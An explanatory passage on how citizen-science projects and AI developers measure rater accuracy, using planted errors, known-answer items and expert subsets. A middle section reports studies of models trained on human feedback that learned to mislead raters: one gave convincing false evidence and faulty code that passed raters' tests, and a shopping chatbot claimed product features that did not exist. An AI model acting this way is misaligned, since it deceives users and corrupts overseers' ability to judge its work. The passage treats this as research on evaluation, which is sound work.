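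About 5% of the simulated lenses looked wrong, judging by complaints in the project's discussion forum. When the software overestimated a galaxy's distance, it also got the mass wrong and drew the arcs too far from the centre. It sometimes turned a nearby spiral galaxy into a lens, although such galaxies are rarely massive enough to be one. The simulated background galaxies were smooth blobs without the bright knots that real ones often have, so the brightest arcs could look too regular. Flaws like these can make simulated lenses easier to spot than real ones, because people may learn to recognise the artificial look.

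The team had also deliberately removed simulated lenses that would have been hard to see, which made the set better for teaching but worse for measuring what volunteers miss. In the first round, the project recovered 94% of simulated lenses. More and colleagues also had a list of 59 real lenses, confirmed or very promising, that earlier software searches had found in the same survey. The first round recovered 39 of them, or 66%.

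Even 66% may be slightly too high, because the forum labelled known lenses and volunteers could look there before voting. But the 59 lenses came from software designed to pick out faint arcs, so they may be harder than average for people to see.

Many of the missed lenses were visible. More's team calculated that counting only expert volunteers' votes would have raised recovery to about 80%, though with more false alarms. The volunteers also found 59 candidates that earlier searches had missed, 29 of them promising, and the new candidates were more varied than those the software had found. The simulations were useful for training and comparing volunteers, but 94% was a poor estimate of the share of real lenses the project would find.

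### Space Warps and Euclid in 2026

The same system now helps to search images from the Euclid space telescope. In *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a search of 68 million galaxies that found 15,072 definite or probable lenses. Neural networks processed every galaxy, volunteers inspected about 300,000 and researchers inspected about 30,000.

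Volunteers worked in two rounds. In the first, they said whether an image contained a lens, and their training images were again simulated lenses and known non-lenses. The formula is the same as in 2015, but the team now calls the result a score. They warn that because the error tables come largely from simulated lenses, a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of images with that score contain a real lens.

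In the second round, volunteers graded the remaining candidates as definite, probable, possible or not a lens. *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this with 769 volunteers and 9,045 images. The 48 training images were all real candidates that researchers had graded, and each had its own feedback. For one image, volunteers read that an arc curved round the central galaxy but no matching image was visible on the other side, and that 90% of the researchers had called the candidate probable.

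Real training images avoid the artificial-looking arcs that simulation can produce, and they include the doubtful cases on which volunteers most need practice. But simulated images have known answers, whereas nobody knows for certain which real candidates are lenses, so their grades are the researchers' opinions. Training on these grades teaches volunteers to agree with the researchers, even where the researchers are wrong.

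The grading system also needs more data on each volunteer. Its error table has 16 entries, one for each combination of the volunteer's grade and the researchers' grade, and a volunteer may have seen only one or two images of a given grade. The software therefore uses a range of plausible tables for each person.

The team still uses simulated lenses to find out which kinds the search misses. In the main search, it planted them at each human stage, and recovery depended mostly on how clearly the arcs stood out from the noise. Lenses with wider arcs were also easier to find. Every stage missed some lenses, even some of the clearest, and two stages that each keep 80% of lenses keep only 64% between them. The team therefore sent images with very high scores straight to the researchers, so that a mistake at a later stage could not remove an obvious lens.

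To estimate how many real lenses they had missed, they added random samples of ordinary images, which can include kinds of lens that nobody thought to simulate. Volunteers saw 50,000 galaxies chosen regardless of the networks' scores, and researchers saw about 3,000 images from the two volunteer rounds, chosen regardless of the volunteers' scores.

From these samples, Holloway and colleagues estimated that the main search found 73% of definite lenses, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 81%. For definite and probable lenses together, the figure was only 34%. They estimated that more than half of the missed definite lenses were lost in the second volunteer round. The team had set a high threshold for that round because researchers had time to inspect only a limited number of images. A lower threshold would have recovered some of these lenses but left researchers with more images to inspect.

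The range is wide because lenses are rare. The networks had rejected 60 million galaxies, and the random sample contained 49,876 of these, so each one represented about 1,200 others. The search found no definite lens in the sample, but a single one would have implied at least 1,200 more in the full set, and the team could not rule out several thousand lenses among the rejected galaxies.

The random samples don't remove every shared blind spot either. Volunteers did the first check of the galaxies the networks had rejected. The team allowed for the lenses that volunteers usually miss, but assumed that volunteers would do as well on these galaxies as on others. The calculation also counts a lens as missed only if researchers would have recognised it, so it leaves out any kind of lens that researchers overlook.

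A planned survey with the 4MOST instrument will provide a better reference by measuring redshifts for about 10,000 lenses. Redshifts can confirm that an arc lies far behind the galaxy it surrounds, which would give Space Warps training images that are both real and reliably labelled. But if the survey observes only candidates from earlier searches, it will be better at identifying false lenses than at finding the ones everybody missed.

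## Known-answer tests of raters

Citizen science projects plant fake planets and lenses in their data to see what volunteers miss. Developers can test raters the same way if they know whether an AI answer is right and don't tell the rater. To know this, they can edit a mistake into a good answer, choose tasks that a program or an answer key can mark, or have people judge the answer again once they have more evidence.

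### Bugs planted in good code

OpenAI used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, an AI model that reviews code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

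Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically took about 50 minutes per program. Other contractors read each review next to the description of the planted bug and scored whether the review mentioned it. They agreed with each other on this more often than on other qualities, such as whether the review contained trivial complaints.

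The contractors caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to spot. A reviewer who lists more possible problems will catch the planted one more often, but the AI reviews also contained more invented bugs, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

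In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair in which one passed all its tests and the other failed. They could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the AI critics did not significantly improve it.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They further trained two small models with a reward meant to imitate human judgement, and had people judge the models' answers from before and after this training.

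In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

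| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares answers to the same questions. A rater guessing at random would accept about half of these wrong answers. After the model's training, raters in the reading task accepted more than half.

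Raters used the full three minutes in the reading task, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. That model produced more convincing false evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. This fits *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which describes how people evaluating fluent AI answers tended to skim and had difficulty noticing contradictions.

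In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that ordinary training caused this. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, according to a check by GPT-4o. The reward model never saw the passage at all, so a model trained under these conditions could not learn to answer correctly, only to sound correct.

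They then repeated the reading experiment with the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. With a newer model, full passages and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts therefore explain why the model failed to learn, but perhaps not why accuracy fell as the reward rose in the original experiment.

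Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the study deliberately limited the information, since real raters can't check long documents either. That is a fair description of many raters, but the 2024 paper does not mention the cuts. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions.

Their criticism casts doubt on how much ordinary training misleads people, but it does not change how the raters judged the answers. Even before the disputed training, the raters accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers, which is a serious error rate for people whose judgements might train a model.

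Later studies used stronger models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people use the web to check 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers. The reference labels came from more careful human checking. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five people was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, which means that many people must have made mistakes on the same sentences. Practice helped more than voting, as individuals from the same pool reached 82.7% in a later round.

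For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive replies. The most common answer among three raters was right for 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model, answering the same questions, was right for 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Where Sonnet was wrong, the raters' most common answer was right only 36.7% of the time.

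Shi's team chose tasks that models find difficult, so these figures don't describe typical AI output. They also accepted datasets in which up to a tenth of the reference labels might be wrong, so some of the raters' "errors" may have been correct. Detection varied widely by task. Without help, raters recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans in one set of detailed examples.

### Judging again with more evidence

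If extra evidence changes people's judgements, their first judgements probably depended on something they couldn't see. Jain and colleagues tested this with 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was unsure, showing different parts of its output to separate groups of raters. Raters who saw none of the output were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw its search results and selected quotations.

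Showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict along with quotations made them more accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made them worse.

Shi's team found a similar problem when an AI model suggested three possible answers, each with a short explanation. On items Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The team did not treat this as a randomised comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, a company that shows raters an AI verdict and counts their corrections may be measuring how readily they defer to the AI.

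OpenAI's study also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its review agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without reviews, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Some of the 24% may come from people accepting false criticism, and the two checks may not have covered comparable answers. But the original raters probably missed problems in many of the "flawless" answers.

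Sometimes the evidence is what happens after someone follows the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given right after a conversation and another on ratings given after the buyer had learned more about the purchase, which they call hindsight feedback. An AI model stood in for the human raters during training and simulated what happened to the buyer.

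The team then tested both chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features they could not see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
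|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The first chatbot had learned to claim features that products didn't have. It took one fact beyond the immediate ratings to tell the two chatbots apart.

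The experiment covered only ten shopping scenarios, each with one clear requirement. Participants who didn't buy anything got no new information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would have kept its rating. Medical or career advice would be harder to test this way, since the outcome may take years and depend partly on luck.

### A detection curve

A detection curve shows what share of errors people catch under different conditions. Suppose a company plants errors of three severities in good answers and gives raters two, ten or thirty minutes to accept or reject each answer. It uses 200 planted errors for each combination, and also 200 correct answers for each time limit. The results might look like this:

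| | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Moderate errors caught | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Subtle errors caught | 6% (no correction possible) | 8% (no correction possible) | 15% |
| Correct answers rejected | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The company can use these figures to estimate how many ordinary answers are wrong. Let $d$ be the share of wrong answers that raters reject and $f$ the share of correct answers they reject by mistake. If a share $e$ of ordinary answers is wrong, the share that raters reject is

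$$q = e\,d + (1-e)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

Suppose raters have ten minutes and reject 13% of ordinary answers. If all the errors are moderate, the true error rate is $(0.13-0.05)/(0.45-0.05)$, or 20%. With only two minutes, the same raters would reject 8%, and the formula would again give 20%.

If the errors were all serious, rejecting 13% would mean an error rate of only 10%. The company therefore needs to know the mix of severities, which it can partly learn by asking raters to describe each error they report. It can then correct the count for each severity separately.

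This correction doesn't work for subtle errors when raters have two or ten minutes. If a fifth of all answers contained such errors, raters with ten minutes would reject 5.6% of answers, compared with 5% if none did. In a sample of 1,000 answers, chance alone could easily produce that difference. The detection rate is also too uncertain, because the gap between the rejection rates for answers with subtle errors (8%) and without them (5%) has a standard error of about 2.5 points and could be zero. The company can report only a lower limit on the error rate, as Willett's team did for galaxies whose features had blurred away. When raters have thirty minutes, a correction is possible but very imprecise.

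False alarms matter most when errors are rare. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, reports a checking method that flagged 37% of 150 planted errors and 5% of 150 correct results. If the method flagged 6% of ordinary calculations, the formula would give an error rate of 3%. But the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 10%. At 2%, the estimated error rate rises to 11%, and at 6% or more there may be no errors.

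Each study of human raters provides only a few points on such a curve. Given ten minutes, Wen's programmers caught 70% of faulty programs before the model's training and 52% afterwards. More time may not help much, since Shi's team found that large increases in time did not consistently make people more accurate.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The correction is only as good as the match between planted and natural errors. In OpenAI's study, the planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than natural bugs from ChatGPT's training data. But the comparison included only natural bugs that a contractor had already found. Bugs that everybody missed may be harder to catch than the planted ones.

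*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a large difference in the opposite direction when it tested the automated checks in a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds doubtful answers. When the checks relied on an AI judge, the system withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had actually produced. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls.

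Suppose the system withholds 37% of correct answers and 40% of all answers in ordinary use. Correcting with the 80% detection rate from planted errors gives an estimated error rate of 3/43, or 7%. Correcting with the detection rate for real errors gives 3/6.7, or 45%, so relying on planted errors would greatly understate how often the system is wrong.

A curve can also go out of date when the model changes. Suppose 60% of the programs from Wen's trained model are wrong and raters never reject a correct one. Raters who catch 52% of the faulty programs will reject 31% of all programs. If the company corrects this with the 70% detection rate from before training, it will estimate an error rate of 44%. It would have to plant new errors, or find new checkable tasks, each time it trained the model to produce answers that raters like.

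Raters may also learn to recognise the tests, as volunteers on Planet Hunters could have from the gaps in their graphs. An edited answer might change style halfway through, or contain a mistake that no AI model would make. McAleese and colleagues trained AI classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace. Larger ones did better, but they may have detected the bugs rather than signs of editing. The team suggests training models to plant the errors, which might produce mistakes more like an AI model's own.

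### How common the errors are

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Researchers have observed this "prevalence effect" in airport baggage screening and in the reading of medical scans. Epping, Caplin and colleagues studied it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), using pictures of white blood cells, some of which showed cancerous cells called blasts.

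They first reanalysed experiments with students, who knew how common blasts were in each block of images. When 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes of seven students missed slightly more, because voting increases errors when most people are wrong.

The team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were known-answer items, on which participants received immediate feedback and were scored for prizes. The rest stood in for the images a client would want labelled, and 20% of these showed blasts. For half of the participants, blasts also made up 20% of the known-answer items, and for the other half they made up 50%. Within each half, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

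When blasts made up 20% of both the known-answer items and the unlabelled images, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. Increasing the share of blasts in the known-answer items to 50% led people to miss fewer blasts and raise more false alarms on the same unlabelled images.

This complicates measuring raters' accuracy. If half of a company's test answers contain errors but only one in twenty ordinary answers does, raters may be more suspicious during the test than at work. The test's values of $d$ and $f$ would then both be too high for the correction. Half of the items in MedPhysBench's test contained planted errors, and every program in OpenAI's evaluation contained a known bug. Epping's participants judged pictures, so the effect may be stronger or weaker when people read AI answers.

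Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known-answer items. One gives feedback and can contain many errors, to keep people alert. The other measures performance, gives no feedback and contains errors as often as ordinary work does. Suppose 2% of a company's answers contain errors. Adding 200 planted errors to 10,000 ordinary answers would raise the share to about 4%, which is much closer to ordinary work than a test in which half the answers are wrong.

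Known-answer items can also correct a crowd's labels afterwards if people give probabilities. With $p$ for the crowd's average probability and $p'$ for the corrected one, the team used

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\alpha\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta,$$

and chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the known-answer images. In one dataset, about 75% of the images with an average probability around 36% really showed blasts. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=2.25$, for example, the formula raises 36% to 75% but leaves 10% almost unchanged.

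The team applied the formula first to each person's answers and then to the average of nine people's answers. In the groups with 20% blasts throughout, the first step alone raised individuals' miss rate to about 60%, possibly because each person had judged too few known-answer images for a stable fit. After the second step, the crowd missed about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of the other images. Crowds of nine who answered yes or no had missed 28% of blasts.

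This worked because the participants rated many of the blasts they missed as more likely to be blasts than other cells, but not likely enough to be classified as blasts.

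## Comparison with experts

Known-answer items need someone who already has the answer. For most galaxies, and for most advice from a chatbot, nobody does. Organisers then often ask specialists to label a small part of the data and compare their labels with the crowd's. The crowd's error has two parts:

$$\text{crowd}-\text{truth}=(\text{crowd}-\text{experts})+(\text{experts}-\text{truth}).$$

An expert subset measures only the difference between crowd and experts. If both make the same mistake, the comparison counts it as agreement.

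### Volunteers and astronomers

Lintott and colleagues checked the first Galaxy Zoo against three professional catalogues and found agreement above 90% in most cases. But they compared only "clean" galaxies, for which at least 80% of the vote went to the same class. These made up 19,649 of the 48,023 galaxies in the sample used for one catalogue and 1,300 of the 2,275 in another, so the agreement rates mostly describe galaxies that volunteers found easy to classify.

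Even among these, agreement depended on the type of galaxy. In the smaller catalogue, three astronomers had classified every galaxy. Volunteers classified 605 of the 1,300 galaxies as spiral, and the astronomers had classified none of those as elliptical or lenticular (having a disk but no arms). Volunteers classified 682 as elliptical. The astronomers agreed on 457 of them, but called 170 lenticular and placed nearly all the rest among the spirals or on the border between lenticular and spiral. Part of this disagreement comes from the website, which had no button for lenticulars and whose instructions did not mention disks.

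In the larger catalogue, the agreement rate depends on whose labels one starts from. Volunteers agreed on 99.9% of the 10,868 clean galaxies that astronomers had called elliptical, but astronomers agreed on only 87% of the 12,534 that volunteers called elliptical. This is because the astronomers had set out to collect a very pure sample and left out doubtful cases.

Volunteers and Longo's first catalogue gave the same direction for 99.6% of the spirals that both had classified. The Galaxy Zoo team looked again at the ten disagreements and found that the mistake was in the expert's catalogue every time.

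Galaxy Zoo 2 asked about finer details, such as whether a galaxy has a bar, a straight band of stars across its centre. Willett and colleagues compared the votes on 5,526 galaxies with the judgements of an astronomer who had classified them alone. They grouped the galaxies by vote fraction and found that the average vote in a group closely followed the share of galaxies in which the astronomer saw a bar, with a correlation of 0.984. The results for each kind of bar look much less impressive:

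| Bar, according to the astronomer | Galaxies in which most volunteers saw a bar |
|---|---|
| Strong | 94% |
| Intermediate | 80% |
| Weak | 32% |
| None | 6% |

Both results can be true because the correlation only requires that groups with more votes for a bar contain more barred galaxies. It does not show which kind of bar is missing from the groups with few votes.

Willett's team suspected that the website led volunteers to miss weak bars. The picture next to the question showed a bar stretching across the whole disk, so volunteers may not have counted shorter ones. In another project, volunteers identified weak bars without difficulty. Lowering the required vote fraction from 0.5 to 0.3 recovers 75% of the weak bars, but no threshold can recover a feature that nobody reported. For example, the astronomer recorded rings in 308 galaxies that received no votes for a ring. Of these, 84%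 were inner rings, which lie between the central bulge and the disk. Volunteers could report a ring only after saying that there was something odd about the galaxy.

The astronomer also missed some bars. When most volunteers saw a bar and the astronomer did not, the galaxy nearly always had one. Experts differ on how short a bar can be and still count. In a catalogue by eleven other astronomers, 42% of galaxies had bars, but the figure falls to 17% without the shortest bars, which the catalogue describes as "barely visible".

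### Rare animals

In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) compared volunteers' labels with experts' on a random sample of images, which is a better test than a comparison limited to easy cases. Their project, Snapshot Serengeti, asks volunteers to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. About 27 people looked at a typical image, and the species with the most votes became its label. Experts reviewed 3,829 images and agreed with the volunteers on 3,750 of them, or 97.9%. Individual experts matched the final expert verdict only 96.6% of the time, so on this measure the crowd did slightly better than one expert. A similar project in the Amazon, AmazonCam Tambopata, reached 93.5%, according to *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches*.

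The 97.9% may be slightly too high. Two of the researchers gave a final verdict when an expert disagreed with the volunteers or found an image especially difficult. If an expert and the crowd confidently made the same mistake, nobody rechecked the image.

The average also hides large differences between species. Volunteers' labels were right for all 87 giraffes and all 28 hippos checked, but for only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves (small, striped relatives of the hyena). If one image in a thousand showed an aardwolf and volunteers mislabeled all of those images, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

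A random sample contains few rare animals, so Swanson's team added random images from those that volunteers had labelled as rare species, bringing the total to 5,558. The added images show how often the label "aardwolf" is wrong, but not how many aardwolves volunteers mistook for something else, because images of those aardwolves carry other labels. The team had to estimate that number from the original random sample. Similarly, a company that asks specialists to review only the AI answers that raters flagged learns how many of the flags were false alarms, but nothing about the errors that raters missed.

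More votes helped with most images. Accuracy was about 90% with five volunteers and 95% with ten. But accuracy stayed low for civets, genets and striped hyenas even with 30 volunteers, so they probably shared some of these mistakes.

Disagreement among volunteers was still a good warning sign of wrong labels here. Swanson's team measured how evenly the votes were spread over different species, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. Labels were right for 99.8% of images scoring below 0.5 and 71% of those scoring above 0.75. People who can't identify an animal presumably guess different species, whereas blurred spiral galaxies don't produce this kind of disagreement.

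### Craters and the people who count them

The experts in these comparisons at least mostly agreed with one another. Robbins, Antonenko and colleagues (2014), in *The variability of crater identification among expert and community crater analysts*, tested whether experts also agree about craters on the Moon. Eight researchers, each with at least six years' experience, marked the craters in the same images. Volunteers on the website Moon Mappers marked the craters in one of those images, which shows the area around the Apollo 15 landing site.

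The experts' counts for that image typically differed from their average by 21%, and by 32% for the largest craters. In the rugged lunar highlands the spread was 35–40%. Scientists estimate a surface's age from the number of craters on it, and their estimates for the landing site ranged from 1.5 to 3.2 billion years depending on whose count they used. The ages based on the experts' combined count and the volunteers' combined count differed by only 0.01 billion years.

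That agreement is less impressive than it looks. The volunteers' catalogue included craters marked by at least seven people, and the team chose seven because it gave the best match with the experts. The overlap between the catalogues is better evidence, since 750 of the volunteers' 813 craters clearly matched one of the experts' 889. Among the smaller craters, the volunteers' catalogue had a lower share of badly eroded ones than the experts' did.

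Much of the disagreement between experts was about what to count. One researcher left out heavily eroded craters on principle. Another left them out when using one computer program but included them when using two others. Robbins had told everyone to mark whatever they would normally call a crater, even when they asked for more guidance. A stricter definition would probably have brought the counts closer together without making anyone better at spotting craters.

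Experts also shared one of the volunteers' biases. On the website, the circle drawn around a crater turned from red to green when it reached 18 pixels wide, and the program saved only green circles. People marking slightly smaller craters tended to stretch the circle until it turned green, so the data contained too many craters just above the limit. Robbins and Antonenko knew about this effect and still caught themselves stretching circles.

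### When experts see the same blur

Experts who classify galaxies from the Sloan survey look at images with the same blur as volunteers do. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues tested both groups with their measure of labelling bias, which compares similar galaxies in sharper and blurrier images. One astronomer, working alone, produced labels that were less biased than the volunteers', but the share of galaxies labelled as spirals still depended on image sharpness. A catalogue by three astronomers had only 1,843 usable galaxies, too few to show a clear difference.

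The comparison also covered only fairly bright galaxies, because the astronomers had not classified fainter ones. It therefore can't show how experts would do on small, faint galaxies, where volunteers have the most trouble.

High agreement between experts can also be limited to easy cases. *Structural classification of galaxies in clusters* discusses an exercise in which six experts sorted 835 large, nearby galaxies. Pairs of experts agreed very well on the types that were easy to classify, but galaxies of those types made up half of the sample or less.

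In the 2026 Euclid trial, volunteers graded lens candidates that about 50 researchers had already graded. Holloway and colleagues found that the researchers were more willing to call a candidate a definite lens or definitely not a lens, while volunteers often called a definite lens "probable". For images that were not lenses, one researcher's vote was worth 1.9 volunteers' votes. Both groups disagreed about the middle grades, and some researchers were much more optimistic than others.

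This trial used the researchers' own consensus as the reference. Holloway's team left out each researcher's votes when measuring that person's skill, which makes the comparison fairer, but researchers still get credit for sharing their colleagues' habits. If researchers as a group call too many objects definite lenses, this measure counts their overconfidence as accuracy.

Volunteers' grades can still save experts a lot of work. If researchers had skipped every image that was at least 90% likely to be a non-lens based on the volunteers' grades, they would have avoided 70% of the non-lenses and lost 1.5% of the definite and probable lenses.

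### Correcting 10,000 labels with 300

If experts are a good enough reference, their labels on a small random subset of items can correct the average of a much larger set of crowd labels. Researchers measure the crowd's average error on the items that both groups labelled, then subtract it from the crowd's average for the whole set. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes this method for machine predictions, but it works the same way for crowd labels.

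Suppose volunteers have labelled 10,000 galaxies and called 3,000 of them spirals, or 30%. Experts label 300 of the same galaxies, chosen at random:

| | Experts say spiral | Experts say smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd says spiral | 90 | 6 |
| Crowd says smooth | 36 | 168 |

The crowd missed 36 spirals and wrongly added 6, so its count is 30 too low. That is 10% of the 300 galaxies, and the corrected share of spirals is 30% + 10%, or 40%. With $c$ for the crowd's label and $e$ for the experts' (1 for spiral, 0 for smooth), $N$ for the 10,000 galaxies and $n$ for the 300, the estimate is

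$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-c_j).$$

The uncertainty comes from the 300 galaxies. The difference $e-c$ is 1 for 36 of them, −1 for 6 and 0 for the other 258. Its variance is $42/300-0.1^2=0.13$, so the standard error of the correction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{300}}\approx 0.021.$$

The true share, as experts would judge it, is therefore probably between 36% and 44% (a 95% confidence interval).

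The expert labels alone give an estimate of 42% spirals (126 of 300), with a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from 36% to 48%. The combined estimate is more precise because experts and crowd agree on most galaxies, so the differences between their labels vary less than the labels themselves. It also corrects for chance in the sampling, since the crowd had called 32% of these 300 galaxies spirals, compared with 30% of the full set. Getting the same precision without the crowd's labels would take about 550 expert labels.

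Adding more crowd labels would barely help, because the size of the expert subset limits the precision. Halving the standard error would take 1,200 expert labels.

A poor crowd can make the estimate worse. If the volunteers had guessed at random but still called 32% of the galaxies spirals, the standard error would be 3.9 points, compared with 2.8 for the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the crowd's labels a weight $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. With $\lambda=1$ the correction works as above, and with $\lambda=0$ the estimate uses only the experts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the crowd's labels are biased. The best weight in the example is about 0.76, which gives an estimate of 40.5% with a standard error of 2.0 points, only a small gain over $\lambda=1$.

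The correction depends on choosing the 300 galaxies at random. If the experts picked bright, nearby galaxies instead, and the crowd's count was only 2 points too low for those, the corrected share would be 32%, with a misleadingly small standard error. For this reason, the professional galaxy catalogues can't provide a correction for all of Galaxy Zoo. One of them covers only 4.5% of the Galaxy Zoo 2 sample, and those are the brighter galaxies.

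Experts can label a larger share of the doubtful items as long as the analysis corrects for this. If volunteers disagreed about 1,000 of the 10,000 galaxies, experts might label 200 of those and 100 of the rest, chosen at random within each group. The analyst would calculate the crowd's average error for each group and combine the two averages with weights of 10% and 90%.

The correction applies to an average and doesn't show which galaxies are mislabelled. It also helps little with rare classes. If one image in a thousand shows an aardwolf, a random subset of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The correction also can't remove an error that experts share with the crowd. If half of the galaxies are really spirals, the estimate of 40% is still 10 percentage points too low, and the confidence interval doesn't include the true value.

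A small trusted set can also help find individual errors. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each preference pair in the training data affects a reward model's performance on trusted pairs, and treats the most harmful pairs as suspect. When people checked the 100 most suspect pairs, they judged 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. This method finds bad labels efficiently, but only the random pairs can be used to estimate the error rate in the whole dataset.

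### Crowd raters and specialists

Specialists do better than crowd workers on some questions about language. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants judged whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Local students who spoke English as a second language were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for native-speaking crowd workers. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in English did no better, at 68.5%, perhaps because they had not understood that this meant expertise in linguistics. A company that relies on raters to declare their own expertise might well recruit ordinary raters instead of experts.

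The comparison is harder to interpret for emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with three experts on 21 aspects of empathic replies. Median agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. Having experts rate a random subset of the replies could correct for that difference.

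Whether it should is less clear. The study calls the difference "empathy inflation", and the experts had training in the theories behind the criteria. The crowd is probably too generous in judging whether a reply meets those criteria, but the experts may be too strict in judging whether it would comfort an ordinary person.

Experts also disagree with one another, more on some questions than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support. Their agreement was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how well it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on a quality called "Endorse". With so few examples, the last figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

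In a much larger comparison, *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of doctors, one of 90 and one of 45, graded the same 5,750 AI answers to medical cases. The doctors used checklists of up to 30 points per answer, which break an overall judgement into smaller, more factual ones. Agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven. Difficult cases included plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care.

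*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another on 93% of ordinary texts but only 60% of texts on which AI models disagreed. Other human coders showed a similar drop. One expert's label is therefore a weak reference on contested texts, and replacing a crowd worker with an expert may only change which side of the dispute the label reflects.

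### Error or legitimate difference

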